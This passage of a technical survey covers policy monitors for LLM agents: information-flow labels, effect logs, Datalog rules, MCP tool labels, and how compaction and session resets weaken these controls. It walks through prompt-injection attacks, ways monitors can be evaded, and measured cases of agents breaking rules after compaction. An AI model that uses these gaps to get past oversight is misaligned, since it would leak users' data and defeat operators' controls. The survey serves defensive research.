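| Context label | If X is a read that tightens the label | No | No | Which documents the agent read, in what order, and what it did |
| Log of completed effects | Yes | Yes | If the harness learns every outcome | How information moved between events |
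| Graph of calls and data flows | Yes | Yes | If the harness learns every outcome | Events that the monitor doesn't observe |

The conversation text is the most detailed record, and some rules need it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* includes a rule that stops an airline's agent from booking baggage the customer didn't ask for, so the monitor has to examine what the customer wrote. But the conversation also contains text written by strangers, and an email that mentions last Monday's legal approval can look much like a record of that approval. For events such as reads and approvals, a harness should therefore rely on the calls it executed.

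A context label is much smaller than a full access history. Kravchenko and colleagues show that with *u* people and *t* levels of trust, a label can tighten at most *u* + *t* − 1 times. For a company with 100 people and two levels, that is 101 changes, no matter how many documents the agent reads. A label can't be used to enforce a rule that allows an action only after Y, because reading never loosens the label. It also can't be used to count emails, because sending one may leave it unchanged.

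### APPA's log of completed effects

APPA combines a label with an append-only log, which the harness can add to but never shorten. Each tool's contract lists the effects that the tool has when it succeeds, such as "release announced". When the tool reports success, the harness adds those effects to a set *E*. A contract can then place two kinds of condition on a call:

- prior(*k*) holds if *k* ∈ *E*
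- no_prior(*k*) holds if *k* ∉ *E*

The first condition means "only after" and the second means "never after". To allow only one announcement, the tool requires no_prior(announced) and adds "announced" to the log when it succeeds.

Each branch has its own label, but all branches share the log. In one Bench-Corp task, an agent must review a confidential personnel file and then tell the whole company that the review is complete. A child branch can read the file and record the review. The parent can then send the notice, because the log records the review and the parent's label is still clean. Sharing the log also stops an agent from announcing a release twice by sending the second email from a child branch that it then abandons.

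These conditions test only whether an effect has ever occurred, not how often or in what order, so a limit on total spending needs extra trusted code that examines the log in more detail. Because the log never shrinks, the agent cannot make a failed no_prior condition hold again, and only an authority with a specific waiver can approve the call.

### SEAgent's graph of agents and tools

A graph also records how events are connected, which matters most when several agents work together. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a monitor that builds a graph of users, agents, databases and individual tool calls. Arrows run from an agent to each call it makes, back to the agent when the result arrives, and between agents when they send messages.

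Tools, agents and databases have fixed labels, such as whether their content is trustworthy and how sensitive their actions are. A policy describes a path through the graph and conditions on the things along it. For example, one policy blocks any call above low sensitivity if a path leads to it from an unverified agent.

Suppose a user installs a web-browsing agent from an outside developer, and hidden instructions in the agent make it ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. A check on the lock agent alone would allow the call, because that agent is trustworthy and has the right to open the door. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. SEAgent finds the path from the browsing agent through the lock agent to the door and blocks the call.

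The graph adds much less for a single agent. Every result flows to the agent and every later call flows from it, so a path connects each source to each later call. SEAgent's main rule against prompt injection blocks consequential writes once the agent has read unfiltered outside content, which is nearly the same as Dongol's fence.

SEAgent interferes less with ordinary work by clearing the graph and the agents' contexts after each user request. Ji and colleagues explain that it has to clear both. If SEAgent cleared only the contexts, an old web search would still count against an unrelated request for a photo. An agent whose context remained after the graph was cleared could still follow a planted instruction to grant location access "on next request", and the monitor would have no record of where the instruction came from. When a new request needs earlier material, a separate model selects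 stored entries and SEAgent restores them with their arrows.

None of the attacks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, succeeded against SEAgent. Without a defence, 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. But Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other benchmarks, so these results don't show how many AgentDojo tasks the agent could still finish. On API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to save a health record or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which seems unwise because anyone can edit it. They didn't enforce any policies in their multi-agent test of usefulness.

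SEAgent also allows a call if no policy matches it, so an attack that nobody anticipated goes through. A system that denies by default would block that attack, but it would also block some legitimate calls.

### Datalog rules over event graphs

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, which keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results. Designers write its policies in Datalog, a language of logical rules that derive new facts from a database. A rule against the lethal trifecta looks roughly like this:

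Tainted(*e*) if UntrustedInput(*e*)  
Tainted(*e*) if DependsOn(*e*, *e*′) and Tainted(*e*′)  
Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*)

The second line applies to its own results, so it follows taint through any number of messages and agents. Two similar lines define HasSecret.

An "only after Y" rule denies the call unless the graph contains Y. One test of FORGE used a team of agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. Agents needed a supervisor's approval before consulting the US drug regulator's labels. In 15 runs, they made 40 unapproved lookups without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both cases. An approval counted only for the session that had obtained it, so a newly started helper couldn't use its predecessor's approval.

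A graph can also show whether an approval is still current. In another case study, a coding agent may push its code only if security scans have covered every recent edit. APPA's two conditions alone can't express this rule, because a "scanned" entry stays in the log after the agent edits the code again.

FORGE orders events by possible influence instead of by time. Suppose one agent reads a stranger's issue at 10:00, and a second agent, which has had no contact with the first, emails a confidential quote to a customer at 10:01. A chronological log can't show that the two events are unrelated. FORGE's graph has no path from the issue to the email, so the rule above allows the email.

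Within one agent's context, however, FORGE treats each message from the model as dependent on everything the model received. The graph therefore blocks as much as a context label would, unless the designer writes rules based on something else. The developers compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo, using the same graph and the older model GPT-4o. In all three configurations below, the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

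| Policy | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES's label rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Rules on what the user requested and where arguments came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The better rules nearly doubled the number of completed tasks without changing the record. A few attacks still succeeded through the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE didn't check.

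A refusal that explains the problem can even help an agent complete its task. In simulated airline customer service, three models completed an average of 81.5% of tasks with FORGE and 74.7% without it, although one model did slightly worse with it. The rules encoded the airline's policies on bookings and cancellations, so blocking a forbidden call often steered the agent toward completing the task correctly.

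Datalog facts are either true or false, but many facts about data are uncertain. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) attaches probabilities to a similar graph. If a redaction tool has sometimes failed to remove sensitive details, the monitor uses that failure rate to estimate the probability that the file the agent wants to send contains such details.

### Checking before a call and again afterwards

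Many monitors check a call against what the agent has already read, so a tool that reads and sends in a single call can get past them. In one Bench-Corp task, a tool called share_legal_packet reads a confidential document from the finance system and emails it to outside counsel. The agent has read nothing confidential when it makes the call, so its context label permits the email. The label tightens only after the document has left the company.

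APPA instead checks the label that the call would produce. The tool's contract declares a label *d* for the data it will read, and APPA tests *ctx* ⊔ *d*, the combination of that label with the context's. Suppose finance staff and outside counsel may both read what is in the context, but only finance staff may read the document. The permitted readers after the call would be

{finance, counsel} ∩ {finance} = {finance}

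Outside counsel isn't in this set, so APPA refuses the call before the tool reads anything.

When a call finishes, APPA checks the actual result before adding it to the context, since a tool may return something its contract didn't mention. This second check keeps the label accurate for later calls, but it can't unsend an email. If the contract for share_legal_packet failed to mention the confidential document, the first check would pass and the document would leak. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore assume that contracts are accurate.

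Some calls break no rule but would make the label more restrictive. APPA requires the agent to either accept that restriction explicitly before such a call runs or use a child branch. Capozucca and colleagues' table of write permissions makes a similar warning possible.

### Parallel calls, shared limits and lost replies

An agent can issue several calls at once while its helpers issue others, so the history a monitor checks may lack an event from a moment earlier. FORGE numbers each update to its graph, and before deciding on a call, the monitor waits until its own copy of the graph includes every update the call may depend on. With 32 agents working at once, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent's side, so the waiting added very little delay.

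The guarantee can fail if a function starts parallel tasks that FORGE doesn't observe separately, because the graph may be incomplete when a decision is due. FORGE also doesn't cover code that opens a raw network connection.

Limits on totals need closer coordination than limits on single calls. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes this permission to two helpers. Each helper stays within its limit, but together they buy two items. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, so that nothing is left for the second helper.

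A lost reply causes a similar problem. If an email service sends a message but its confirmation never arrives, APPA's log doesn't record that the message was sent. The agent may then try again, pass the no_prior check, and send a duplicate. Kravchenko and colleagues recommend confirming the outcome with the service or giving each request an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeat.

Identifiers work well for ordinary programs, which repeat exactly the same request. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may react to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting an order or choosing another tool. The service then cannot recognise the second attempt as a retry. They suggest keeping the uncertain request on record and treating its share of the limit as possibly spent until the service reports what happened.

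### Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet

The harness and the network can also enforce different permissions at the same time. For example, a harness may withdraw an agent's messaging tool while a program that the agent started earlier still has an open connection to an outside server. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes a remedy for Cloudflare called the Trust Ratchet, which delays releasing the secret until every component has adopted the tighter permissions. FORGE instead delays its decision until the record is complete.

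Before a task starts, the operator specifies which events tighten the agent's permissions and what each one removes. A request for protected data then goes through these steps:

1. The harness receives the response and holds it outside the model's context.
2. A central store records the narrower permissions under a new version number. It handles such changes one at a time, so two parallel reads can't overwrite each other's restrictions.
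3. Each enforcement point stops using the old permissions and clears its cached decisions. The harness cancels old calls or lets them finish, and the network closes open connections or authorises them again.
4. Each enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the new version.
5. Once every confirmation has arrived, the harness gives the response to the model. If one is missing or late, the model doesn't get the data.

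If the harness can't tell whether a response is protected without examining its content, it holds the whole response until it has classified it.

Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. It fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares the report with two ledgers, and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It can also open support cases with the processor. Because the report is protected, the agent loses access to the processor and its support desk once it receives the report, and keeps access only to the two ledgers and the finance channel.

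One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness blocks the agent's attempt to do so, although the task originally allowed support cases. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network blocks that too. The summary can't carry the account history either, because it contains only a status and some totals, with no free text, and trusted code posts it to a fixed channel.

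A drawback of the ratchet is that the agent presumably discovers most discrepancies by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it can no longer open a support case about them. Not even a person can restore the permission during the task. The company has to authorise a new task, and any protected data that enters it keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step declassifies it.

The Trust Ratchet is a reference architecture, and Silverlock reports no measurements of delays or lost work. The architecture also assumes that each task runs under one fixed authority. An agent in a shared channel might summarise revenue figures for Alice and then get a question from Bob, who is not allowed to see them. Reusing Alice's cached answer would leak the figures, while limiting the agent to what both are allowed to see would make it less useful to Alice. Silverlock considers this problem unsolved.

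### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

These monitors need information about what each tool reads and where it sends data. Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol has had standard fields in which a server can specify whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside parties.

The fields are only hints, and a client can rely on them only if it trusts the server. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns on its blog that a server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. Hints also describe a whole tool, so a tool that reads both private and public repositories has the same hints for both. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed more fields for trust and sensitivity, but the Model Context Protocol list of proposals still showed these as a draft in July 2026.

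Microsoft already puts its labels in the protocol's general metadata field, where clients that don't recognise them can ignore them. A label can cover a whole result or a single part of it. Servers can attach policies to their tools in the same way. Microsoft's policy for Teams looks up a channel's members each time a message is sent, so the audience includes anyone who has just joined.

GitHub's tool server can now label its results as trusted or untrusted if the client turns this on. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents the rules as of May. Files from public repositories are untrusted, because anyone can propose changes to them, and files from private repositories are trusted. Issues are always untrusted, even in private repositories. This is stricter than Microsoft's description, in which private issues are trusted. The stricter rule is safer for a team that copies customers' bug reports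 into a private repository.

The same rules label an empty search result as public, on the grounds that it reveals no repository data. This recreates the leak from the merger search. The rules may have changed since, because the latest version of the software no longer includes this package, according to pkg.go.dev.

Labels do nothing until a client or gateway enforces them. Microsoft describes three places where that can happen:

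| Software | What it does | Coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Keeps a context label and checks calls against it | Selected tools from GitHub's server, and no other servers | Experimental, behind a flag |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Keeps a context label, hides untrusted results and checks calls | Agents whose developers turn it on | Part of the Python core package |
| Microsoft's labelling gateway | Adds labels and policies for servers that lack them | Selected tools for Microsoft's mail and Teams services; others need setting up tool by tool | Open source, for experiments |

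Turning on the Copilot flag therefore protects a developer against the attack on her two repositories only as long as the agent uses just the covered tools.

### Tools without labels

Many Model Context Protocol servers describe their tools incompletely or not at all. The protocol's default is to assume that an undescribed tool makes changes, may destroy data and interacts with external entities. But the project acknowledges that clients vary in how strictly they apply this default.

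Microsoft suggests deriving labels and policies from the hints. Results from tools that deal with outsiders become untrusted, and results from tools that require a login become private. A read-only tool that deals with outsiders may receive only public data, and destructive tools may always need the user's approval. Under the protocol's defaults, the user would then have to approve every call to a tool that has no hints. The rules also fail if a server provides false hints. The harness would always allow a tool marked as read-only and closed to outsiders, so a malicious server could mark its tool that way and collect secrets from the arguments.

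APPA marks an unlabelled result as unknown and lets the agent continue. When a later call depends on the missing label, trusted code must supply one within a limit the operator set in advance. If it can't, APPA refuses the call. A company can therefore start with few labels and add more where calls are refused.

### SAMOS and the loss of protocol sessions

A gateway between the harness and the tools can enforce a policy without changes to the agent. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, a gateway that keeps one confidentiality level for each session. Someone has to label each tool by hand to show whether the data it reads and writes has high or low confidentiality.

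In the GitHub attack, the agent reads a public issue, which sets the session's level to low. SAMOS then blocks it from opening a private repository. This stops the attack one step earlier than Omnigent's trifecta policy. But an agent that has read any public issue also can't read private code, even to write a private report. SAMOS in effect treats everything public as hostile, because it has no separate integrity label.

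Marking whole tools is also a problem because GitHub's file reader opens both public and private files. Ntousakis considers having the tool report each file's level, or splitting the tool into public and private versions. The thesis tests SAMOS only on this attack and gives no benchmark results.

A gateway also has to identify which calls come from the same context. SAMOS opens a new session whenever a client connects to a server, but the July 28 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions and their identifiers. GitHub (2026) has deleted the session store from its own server. Vaswani (2026) notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that servers didn't have to assign session identifiers even before this change.

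To connect several calls, a server now issues a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary tool argument. This is better suited to tracking a shopping basket than an access history, because planted text could cause the model to omit the handle or use a different one. The gateway would then check the request against a clean record. To prevent this, the harness would have to attach its own identifier to every request, where the model can't change it.

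## What compaction does to the record and to the rules

A gateway can lose track of an agent's reads when a protocol stops identifying sessions. The harness can cause a similar loss during a session when it has to shorten the context by summarizing or dropping older parts, which is called compaction. Compaction can remove the record of where text came from and the rules the agent is supposed to follow, both of which a policy may depend on.

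### When and how harnesses compact

A model can read only a limited amount of text at each step, and old messages add to the cost of every later step. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, handles this in a typical way. According to its documentation, it compacts automatically when a session approaches the model's limit. Users can also start a compaction, tell the summariser what to focus on, or set a lower threshold. Compaction works the same way for the several Claude models that accept a million tokens (words or parts of words).

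During compaction, a structured summary replaces the conversation. Claude Code then re-reads up to five of the files that the agent has read or edited, choosing those modified most recently. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, only its path comes back. What happens to an instruction depends on how it entered the context, as Anthropic explains:

| Instruction | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Unchanged, because it isn't part of the message history |
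| The project's main instruction file | Reloaded from disk |
| Rules for particular files or folders | Gone until the agent opens a matching file again |
| Skills (packaged instructions for one type of task) | Reloaded up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total, with the oldest dropped first |
| Hooks (programs that the harness runs at set points) | Unaffected, because they are code |

An instruction that the user typed during the conversation is part of the message history, so it survives only if the summary includes it.

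Other harnesses drop the oldest messages without summarising them. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes a message buffer in Microsoft's AutoGen framework that works this way. It also cites reports of agents compacting at as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.

### The label of a summary

A summary is text that a model wrote after reading the old messages. It is therefore derived data, and Denning's condition applies: a result must be at least as restricted as each of its inputs. If the summariser read messages with the labels *ℓ*₁ to *ℓ*ₖ, the summary needs the label

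*L*(summary) = *ℓ*₁ ⊔ *ℓ*₂ ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*ₖ

If messages *k* + 1 to *n* stay in the context, the context label after compaction is

*L*(summary) ⊔ *ℓ*ₖ₊₁ ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*ₙ

The label after compaction equals the label before it, because labels combine to the same result however they are grouped. It also stays the same if the harness later summarises the summary.

There is reason to be this strict even with a three-sentence summary that quotes nothing from a hostile document. A salary takes up only a few characters, and a false claim about what the project's maintainers want can survive repeated paraphrasing. The harness can't reliably tell whether the summary contains either.

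Dropping messages doesn't clear the context's label either. Suppose the harness deletes a stranger's issue and keeps everything after it. The model wrote some of those later messages while the issue was in its context, so under FIDES's rules they carry the label the context had then. Each new response inherits that label from them. By the time the harness drops the last of these messages, the model has written newer ones with the same label.

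### One session through three designs

Suppose the developer with two repositories asks her agent to work through the new public issues. The agent reads a stranger's issue, looks at the private code, edits a file there and runs tests for an hour. The context label is now (U, team), meaning untrusted and readable only by her team. The harness then compacts the context, and the agent tries to post a public comment. Under the label from before compaction, all four of the earlier policies for combining integrity and confidentiality would have blocked the comment.

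When the harness stores the label in a variable outside the context, it updates the label whenever something enters the context. Compaction rewrites the messages but not the variable, so the policies still block the comment.

A harness can **recompute the context label before each call** by combining the labels of everything now in the context. If the summary carries its proper label, the result is again (U, team). But a harness may treat the summary as its own text and mark it trusted and public. The context label then becomes (T, everyone), and every policy allows the comment.

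A partial loss is harder to notice. Suppose this harness reloads recently edited files after compaction, as Claude Code does. It reloads the private file with its label, (T, team), but not the issue, which was never a file. The new context label is (T, team), which has the correct confidentiality but marks the context as trusted even though the summary may still contain the attacker's request. A policy that requires both conditions still blocks the comment. Microsoft's "either" policy allows it, because a trusted context suggests that the developer wanted the release.

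When the harness has no labels, a reviewing model (or the agent itself) has to infer from the context what the agent has read. The reviewer can refuse the agent's comment if the summary mentions that the request came from an issue filed by a stranger and that the agent read private code, but it has no grounds to refuse if the summary describes only the bug and the fix. The outcome therefore depends on what the summariser writes, which can be influenced by text planted in the material being summarised.

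| How the harness knows the history | Label after compaction | Public comment |
|---|---|---|
| Stored label | (U, team) | Refused |
| Recomputed, with the summary labelled correctly | (U, team) | Refused |
| Recomputed, with the summary marked trusted and public, and the private file reloaded | (T, team) | Allowed by two of the four policies |
| Recomputed, with the summary marked trusted and public, and nothing reloaded | (T, everyone) | Allowed by all four |
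| Text only | None | Depends on the summary |

When a recomputed label relaxes by mistake, the policy itself works perfectly. It reaches the right decision about a context that doesn't exist. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) expresses this distinction as a bound:

Pr(unsafe call allowed) ≤ Pr(recorded context is wrong) + Pr(unsafe call allowed | recorded context is right)

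A proof about a policy engine limits only the last term. If compaction loses labels, the second-to-last term increases, so a harness with a fully verified policy can still leak the developer's salary.

### Where products keep the history

Omnigent, FIDES, APPA and AWS's service all keep their history outside the text, so compaction shouldn't erase it as long as the harness doesn't start a new session in the process.

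Zhou and Zhang note that history-based checks can enforce relationships between calls only when the monitor observes those calls. A gateway between the harness and the tools observes the calls that pass through it, but it never observes compaction, because compaction is not a tool call. If the gateway keeps its own record, the old restrictions therefore remain in force after compaction, which is the safe outcome.

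It is less clear how GitHub Copilot CLI and Microsoft's Agent Framework handle their context labels during compaction. A developer can test this by having the agent read an untrusted page, forcing a compaction, and trying a call that the policy blocked before the compaction.

Claude Code's auto mode relies on the transcript text, at least for rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, its reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' output. If the user writes "don't push until I review", the reviewer blocks pushes. Claude Code doesn't store that sentence as a rule, so the reviewer finds it again in the transcript at each check. Anthropic warns that the boundary can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it.

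For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings, which blocks the action before it reaches the reviewing model. An "ask" rule forces a prompt for the user's approval instead. Both survive compaction because they are outside the context, but they are less flexible than the sentence they replace. A deny rule doesn't expire when the developer finishes her review, and a rule of either type that names only a command applies whether or not the agent has read anything dangerous.

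### Long sessions stay restricted

Compaction prolongs the restrictions that a correct label places on an agent. Without compaction, a full context window would force the developer to start a new session with a clean label. Anthropic points out that compaction lets the session continue. An issue that the agent reads on Monday morning can therefore keep it from posting in public on Tuesday, several compactions after the last of the issue's wording disappeared. The label probably overstates the danger more with each summary, but the harness can't measure by how much.

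A harness could try to relax the label safely by writing the summary only from trusted, public messages and discarding the rest. This extends Siddiqui and colleagues' method for single responses to a whole conversation. It is sound only if the harness also discards everything the agent wrote after reading the issue, which is nearly all the work in the developer's session.

Delegating work to a sub-agent saves space in the parent agent's context but doesn't by itself remove the label's restrictions. A Claude Code sub-agent reads files in its own context and returns only a summary and some metadata. The summary is free text derived from everything the sub-agent read, so, like a compaction summary, it needs the combined label of all its sources. An APPA child branch avoids the restriction only because its answer has a fixed form that the operator has agreed to trust.

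The developer could also endorse the summary. She is more likely to read half a page carefully than an entire issue thread, so compaction may be a good time to ask her. But she would still miss a planted claim that reads like an ordinary project decision.

### Rules that the summary leaves out

Compaction can also remove rules that exist only as text in the context. In Chen's example, an assistant has a standing rule against emailing anyone outside the company, so it refuses to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer. Later, the harness compacts the context, and the summary records the state of the task but omits the rule. When the user repeats the request, the assistant sends the contract.

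Chen built a benchmark, ConstraintRot, to measure how often this happens. Each run begins with a rule, continues with harmless work, and ends with a request that would break the rule. The agent answers with a single tool call, and ordinary code checks whether the call has the forbidden effect. Five of the nine tasks involve company rules that a model would have no other reason to follow, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email. The other four involve actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

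The main experiment had 1,323 runs on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, under seven conditions. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30%, compared with 47% when there was no rule at all, so compaction removed almost two thirds of the rule's effect. The rate varied widely between models, from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, though each per-model figure comes from only 27 runs.

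Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points on tasks with company rules and by 6 points on the others, where the models' training still restrained them. A rule such as "don't comment in public after reading private code" is the more vulnerable kind, because public comments are normally harmless and nothing in a model's training forbids them.

To find out whether the missing rule was the cause, Chen had a language model judge whether each summary still contained it. The analysis covered five models and included runs with text planted to influence the summary. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary dropped it. A majority vote of three other judges on a smaller sample gave nearly the same split.

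That comparison can't rule out other differences between good and bad summaries as the cause, but an experiment with GLM-5.1 nearly does. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen removed it from a summary, and in none when Chen restored it to the same summary. The model also didn't break the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't explain the failures.

Agents may follow prohibitions less reliably in much longer conversations. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports 4,416 trials with 12 models. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with rules that required an action stayed at 100%. The paper's explanation is that an agent leaves no trace in the conversation when it obeys a prohibition, so nothing reinforces the rule as the context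 grows. If so, keeping a prohibition in the context is necessary but may not be enough.

### The summariser matters more than the agent

In many harnesses, one model can write the summary and another can act on it. Chen tested every combination of three models on the five company rules, with 15 runs for each. The table shows the share of runs that broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
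|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because its own summaries kept the rule. When it was given DeepSeek's summaries instead, it broke the rule in more than half the runs. Average violation rates ranged from 9% to 60% depending on which model wrote the summaries, and from 29% to 55% depending on which model acted as the agent. A harness that saves money by having a cheaper model write the summaries could therefore lead a better model to break the rule.

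Shorter summaries lose rules more often. As Chen cut the permitted length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Fifteen words is far below what a coding agent would normally use, so the result for longer summaries is more relevant. Even at 300 words, about one summary in eight lost the rule. The losses also accumulate with repeated compaction, and in a separate test violations reached 78% after four rounds.

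The violation rate also depended on the method of compaction. It was 38% when the harness dropped the oldest messages, 26% when a model summarised them, and zero when the harness kept the beginning and end of the conversation and cut the middle. The last method had an advantage because every run stated its rule at the beginning. It would not protect a rule that the user added halfway through.

Chen found the same failure in existing frameworks. With DeepSeek as the model and 20 runs per test, violations rose to 65% in LangGraph, 95% with LangMem's summariser and 100% with AutoGen's buffer of recent messages. Because these tests used ordinary framework components, the benchmark is harder to dismiss as artificial.

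### Protecting rules from compaction

Whether a rule survives compaction depends largely on where it is stored. Chen gave three models the same company rules in four ways and compared violation rates before and after compaction. The rate rose by 50 percentage points when the user had stated the rule, 45 points when it came from saved memory, and 33 points when a tool had returned it. The rate did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved.

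Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, gives other rules the same protection. The harness copies each rule into a separate store, puts it back word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is there. Claude Code does something similar when it reloads a project's main instruction file.

With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main experiment, even when text was planted to influence the summary. The pinned text took about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. Across three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted context. Marking outside content as untrusted, a common defence against prompt injection, can't restore a rule that the summary has lost, and it left the violation rate at about 43%.

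Chen notes that pinning works only if the harness can extract the rule as a quotable sentence, so it can't protect an expectation that the user never put into words. Chen also notes that pinning keeps the rule in the context but doesn't make the agent obey it. When a recent message impersonated the operator and claimed to replace the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced violations only to 10%. The model still has to judge from text whether a message really came from the operator, which is the weakness that prompt injection exploits.

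An earlier version of *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives reason to expect limited gains from pinning rules. It evaluated SafeContext, a layer that pins rules and can add reminders when space runs short. On three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, SafeContext improved compliance only slightly over dropping old messages. Most of the overall gain disappeared when SafeContext was compared with a careful, structured method of compaction. Exact compliance remained low throughout.

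The two results are compatible. In Chen's main experiment, no model broke a rule that stood in full in its context, so the models obeyed again once the rule was restored. A small model that often ignores visible rules benefits much less from restoring them. In Santos-Grueiro's additional tests on the same three small models, the models proposed a forbidden action in 40.5% of runs with pinned rules and in 25.0% when the harness simply cut old messages. But on six commercial models, repeating the exact rule at the end of the context reduced the rate from 28.0% to 13.7%.

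The latest version of the paper is mainly about whether rules reach the model. Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded sessions from AutoGen and from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, while reducing the space available. Rules in protected positions always survived, but those stored as ordinary messages were often lost. In one AutoGen configuration, they had all disappeared by the time the other material filled three quarters of its allotted space. The fullest of the original recordings used only about 11% of its space, so these tests don't show how often agents lose rules in practice.

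Pinned rules can also fail silently if there are too many of them. In 25 of 48 test cases, the active rules didn't fit into the space reserved for them, and a simple pinning system called the model anyway with some of them missing. A check before the call stopped the agent in all 25 cases. This makes the agent less available, since it does nothing until somebody makes more room or divides the task, but without the check it would run with rules missing and give no sign of it.

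Losing a rule doesn't always lead to a violation. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 tests on five models with an unsafe tool available throughout, and none of the models proposed an unsafe action. This is weaker evidence than 90 tests would suggest, because the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of them, and the tool descriptions contained hints about it in all 90. If the true violation rate were 14%, 20 independent runs would still produce no violations about 5% of the time.

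In Santos-Grueiro's additional tests, a monitor outside the model checked each proposed action against a structured copy of the rules. It blocked every violation those rules could express, including in runs where compaction had removed the rule from the context.

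## What survives a reset: new sessions and persistent memory

A session continues after compaction, and a correct label keeps its restrictions in place. Starting a new session with an empty context seems to remove both the old text and the restrictions. Meta's Rule of Two relies on this, because its limit of two properties applies per session, and a fresh context window starts a new one. The developer's agent could therefore read strangers' issues in one session and work on her private code in the next.

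This is sound if nothing else carries over. An injection influences the model through the context, so it has no influence once the context is empty. Dongol's looping agent, which failed every test while it kept old emails, passed when each round began in a fresh session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes a wider benefit. If an agent discards everything at the end of a task, its designer can judge each task separately, by whether the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. Judging tasks separately no longer works once something from an earlier task can affect the next one.

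### What crosses the boundary

Most useful agents keep something. Persistent memory is the obvious example, but an earlier session can affect a later one in several other ways:

| What carries over | How it can affect the next session |
|---|---|
| Memory entries | The harness loads a note that the agent wrote after reading a stranger's issue |
| Files and drafts | The agent opens a half-finished comment that contains private details |
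| Task descriptions | One session writes the instructions for the next |
| Restored message histories | The application reloads an old conversation, including the stranger's text |
| Permissions and schedules | A saved credential still works, or a scheduled task starts by itself |
| Changes in outside services | The agent reads a file or calendar entry that it created under an attacker's influence |

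The last row is the easiest to miss, because the data leaves the agent and comes back labelled with a new origin. Suppose an attacker's issue leads the agent to add a sentence to an instruction file in the private repository. Omnigent's trifecta policy would allow this, since the agent has read nothing private. In the next session, GitHub's labelling rules would mark the whole file as trusted because it comes from a private repository, even though nobody has endorsed the attacker's sentence.

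A new session therefore needs a starting label that covers everything the harness loads. If it loads the user's request and the saved items *m*₁ to *m*ₖ, the label should be

*ctx*₀ = *L*(request) ⊔ *L*(*m*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*m*ₖ)

This equals (T, everyone) only if every item is trusted and public. Silverlock's Trust Ratchet has a similar requirement for new tasks.

### One note, two sessions

Suppose the developer's agent reads the public issues on Monday. In one of them, a stranger claims that the project's release announcements always include the current build settings, which are in the private repository. The agent saves this as a note about how the project works. On Tuesday, in a new session, the developer asks it to announce a release. The harness loads the note, and the agent reads the settings and proposes a public announcement that contains them.

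The outcome depends on whether the note kept Monday's label, (U, everyone):

| Tuesday's session | Note loaded as trusted | Note loaded with its label |
|---|---|---|
| After loading the request and the note | (T, everyone) | (U, everyone) |
| After reading the private settings | (T, team) | (U, team) |
| Announcement under "integrity only" | Allowed | Refused |
| Announcement under "either" | Allowed | Refused |
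| Announcement under "confidentiality only" or "both" | Refused | Refused |

Omnigent's trifecta policy would also allow the announcement if its flags are off at the start of each session, because only the private flag would be on. Each session satisfies the Rule of Two, but the sessions together complete the attack.

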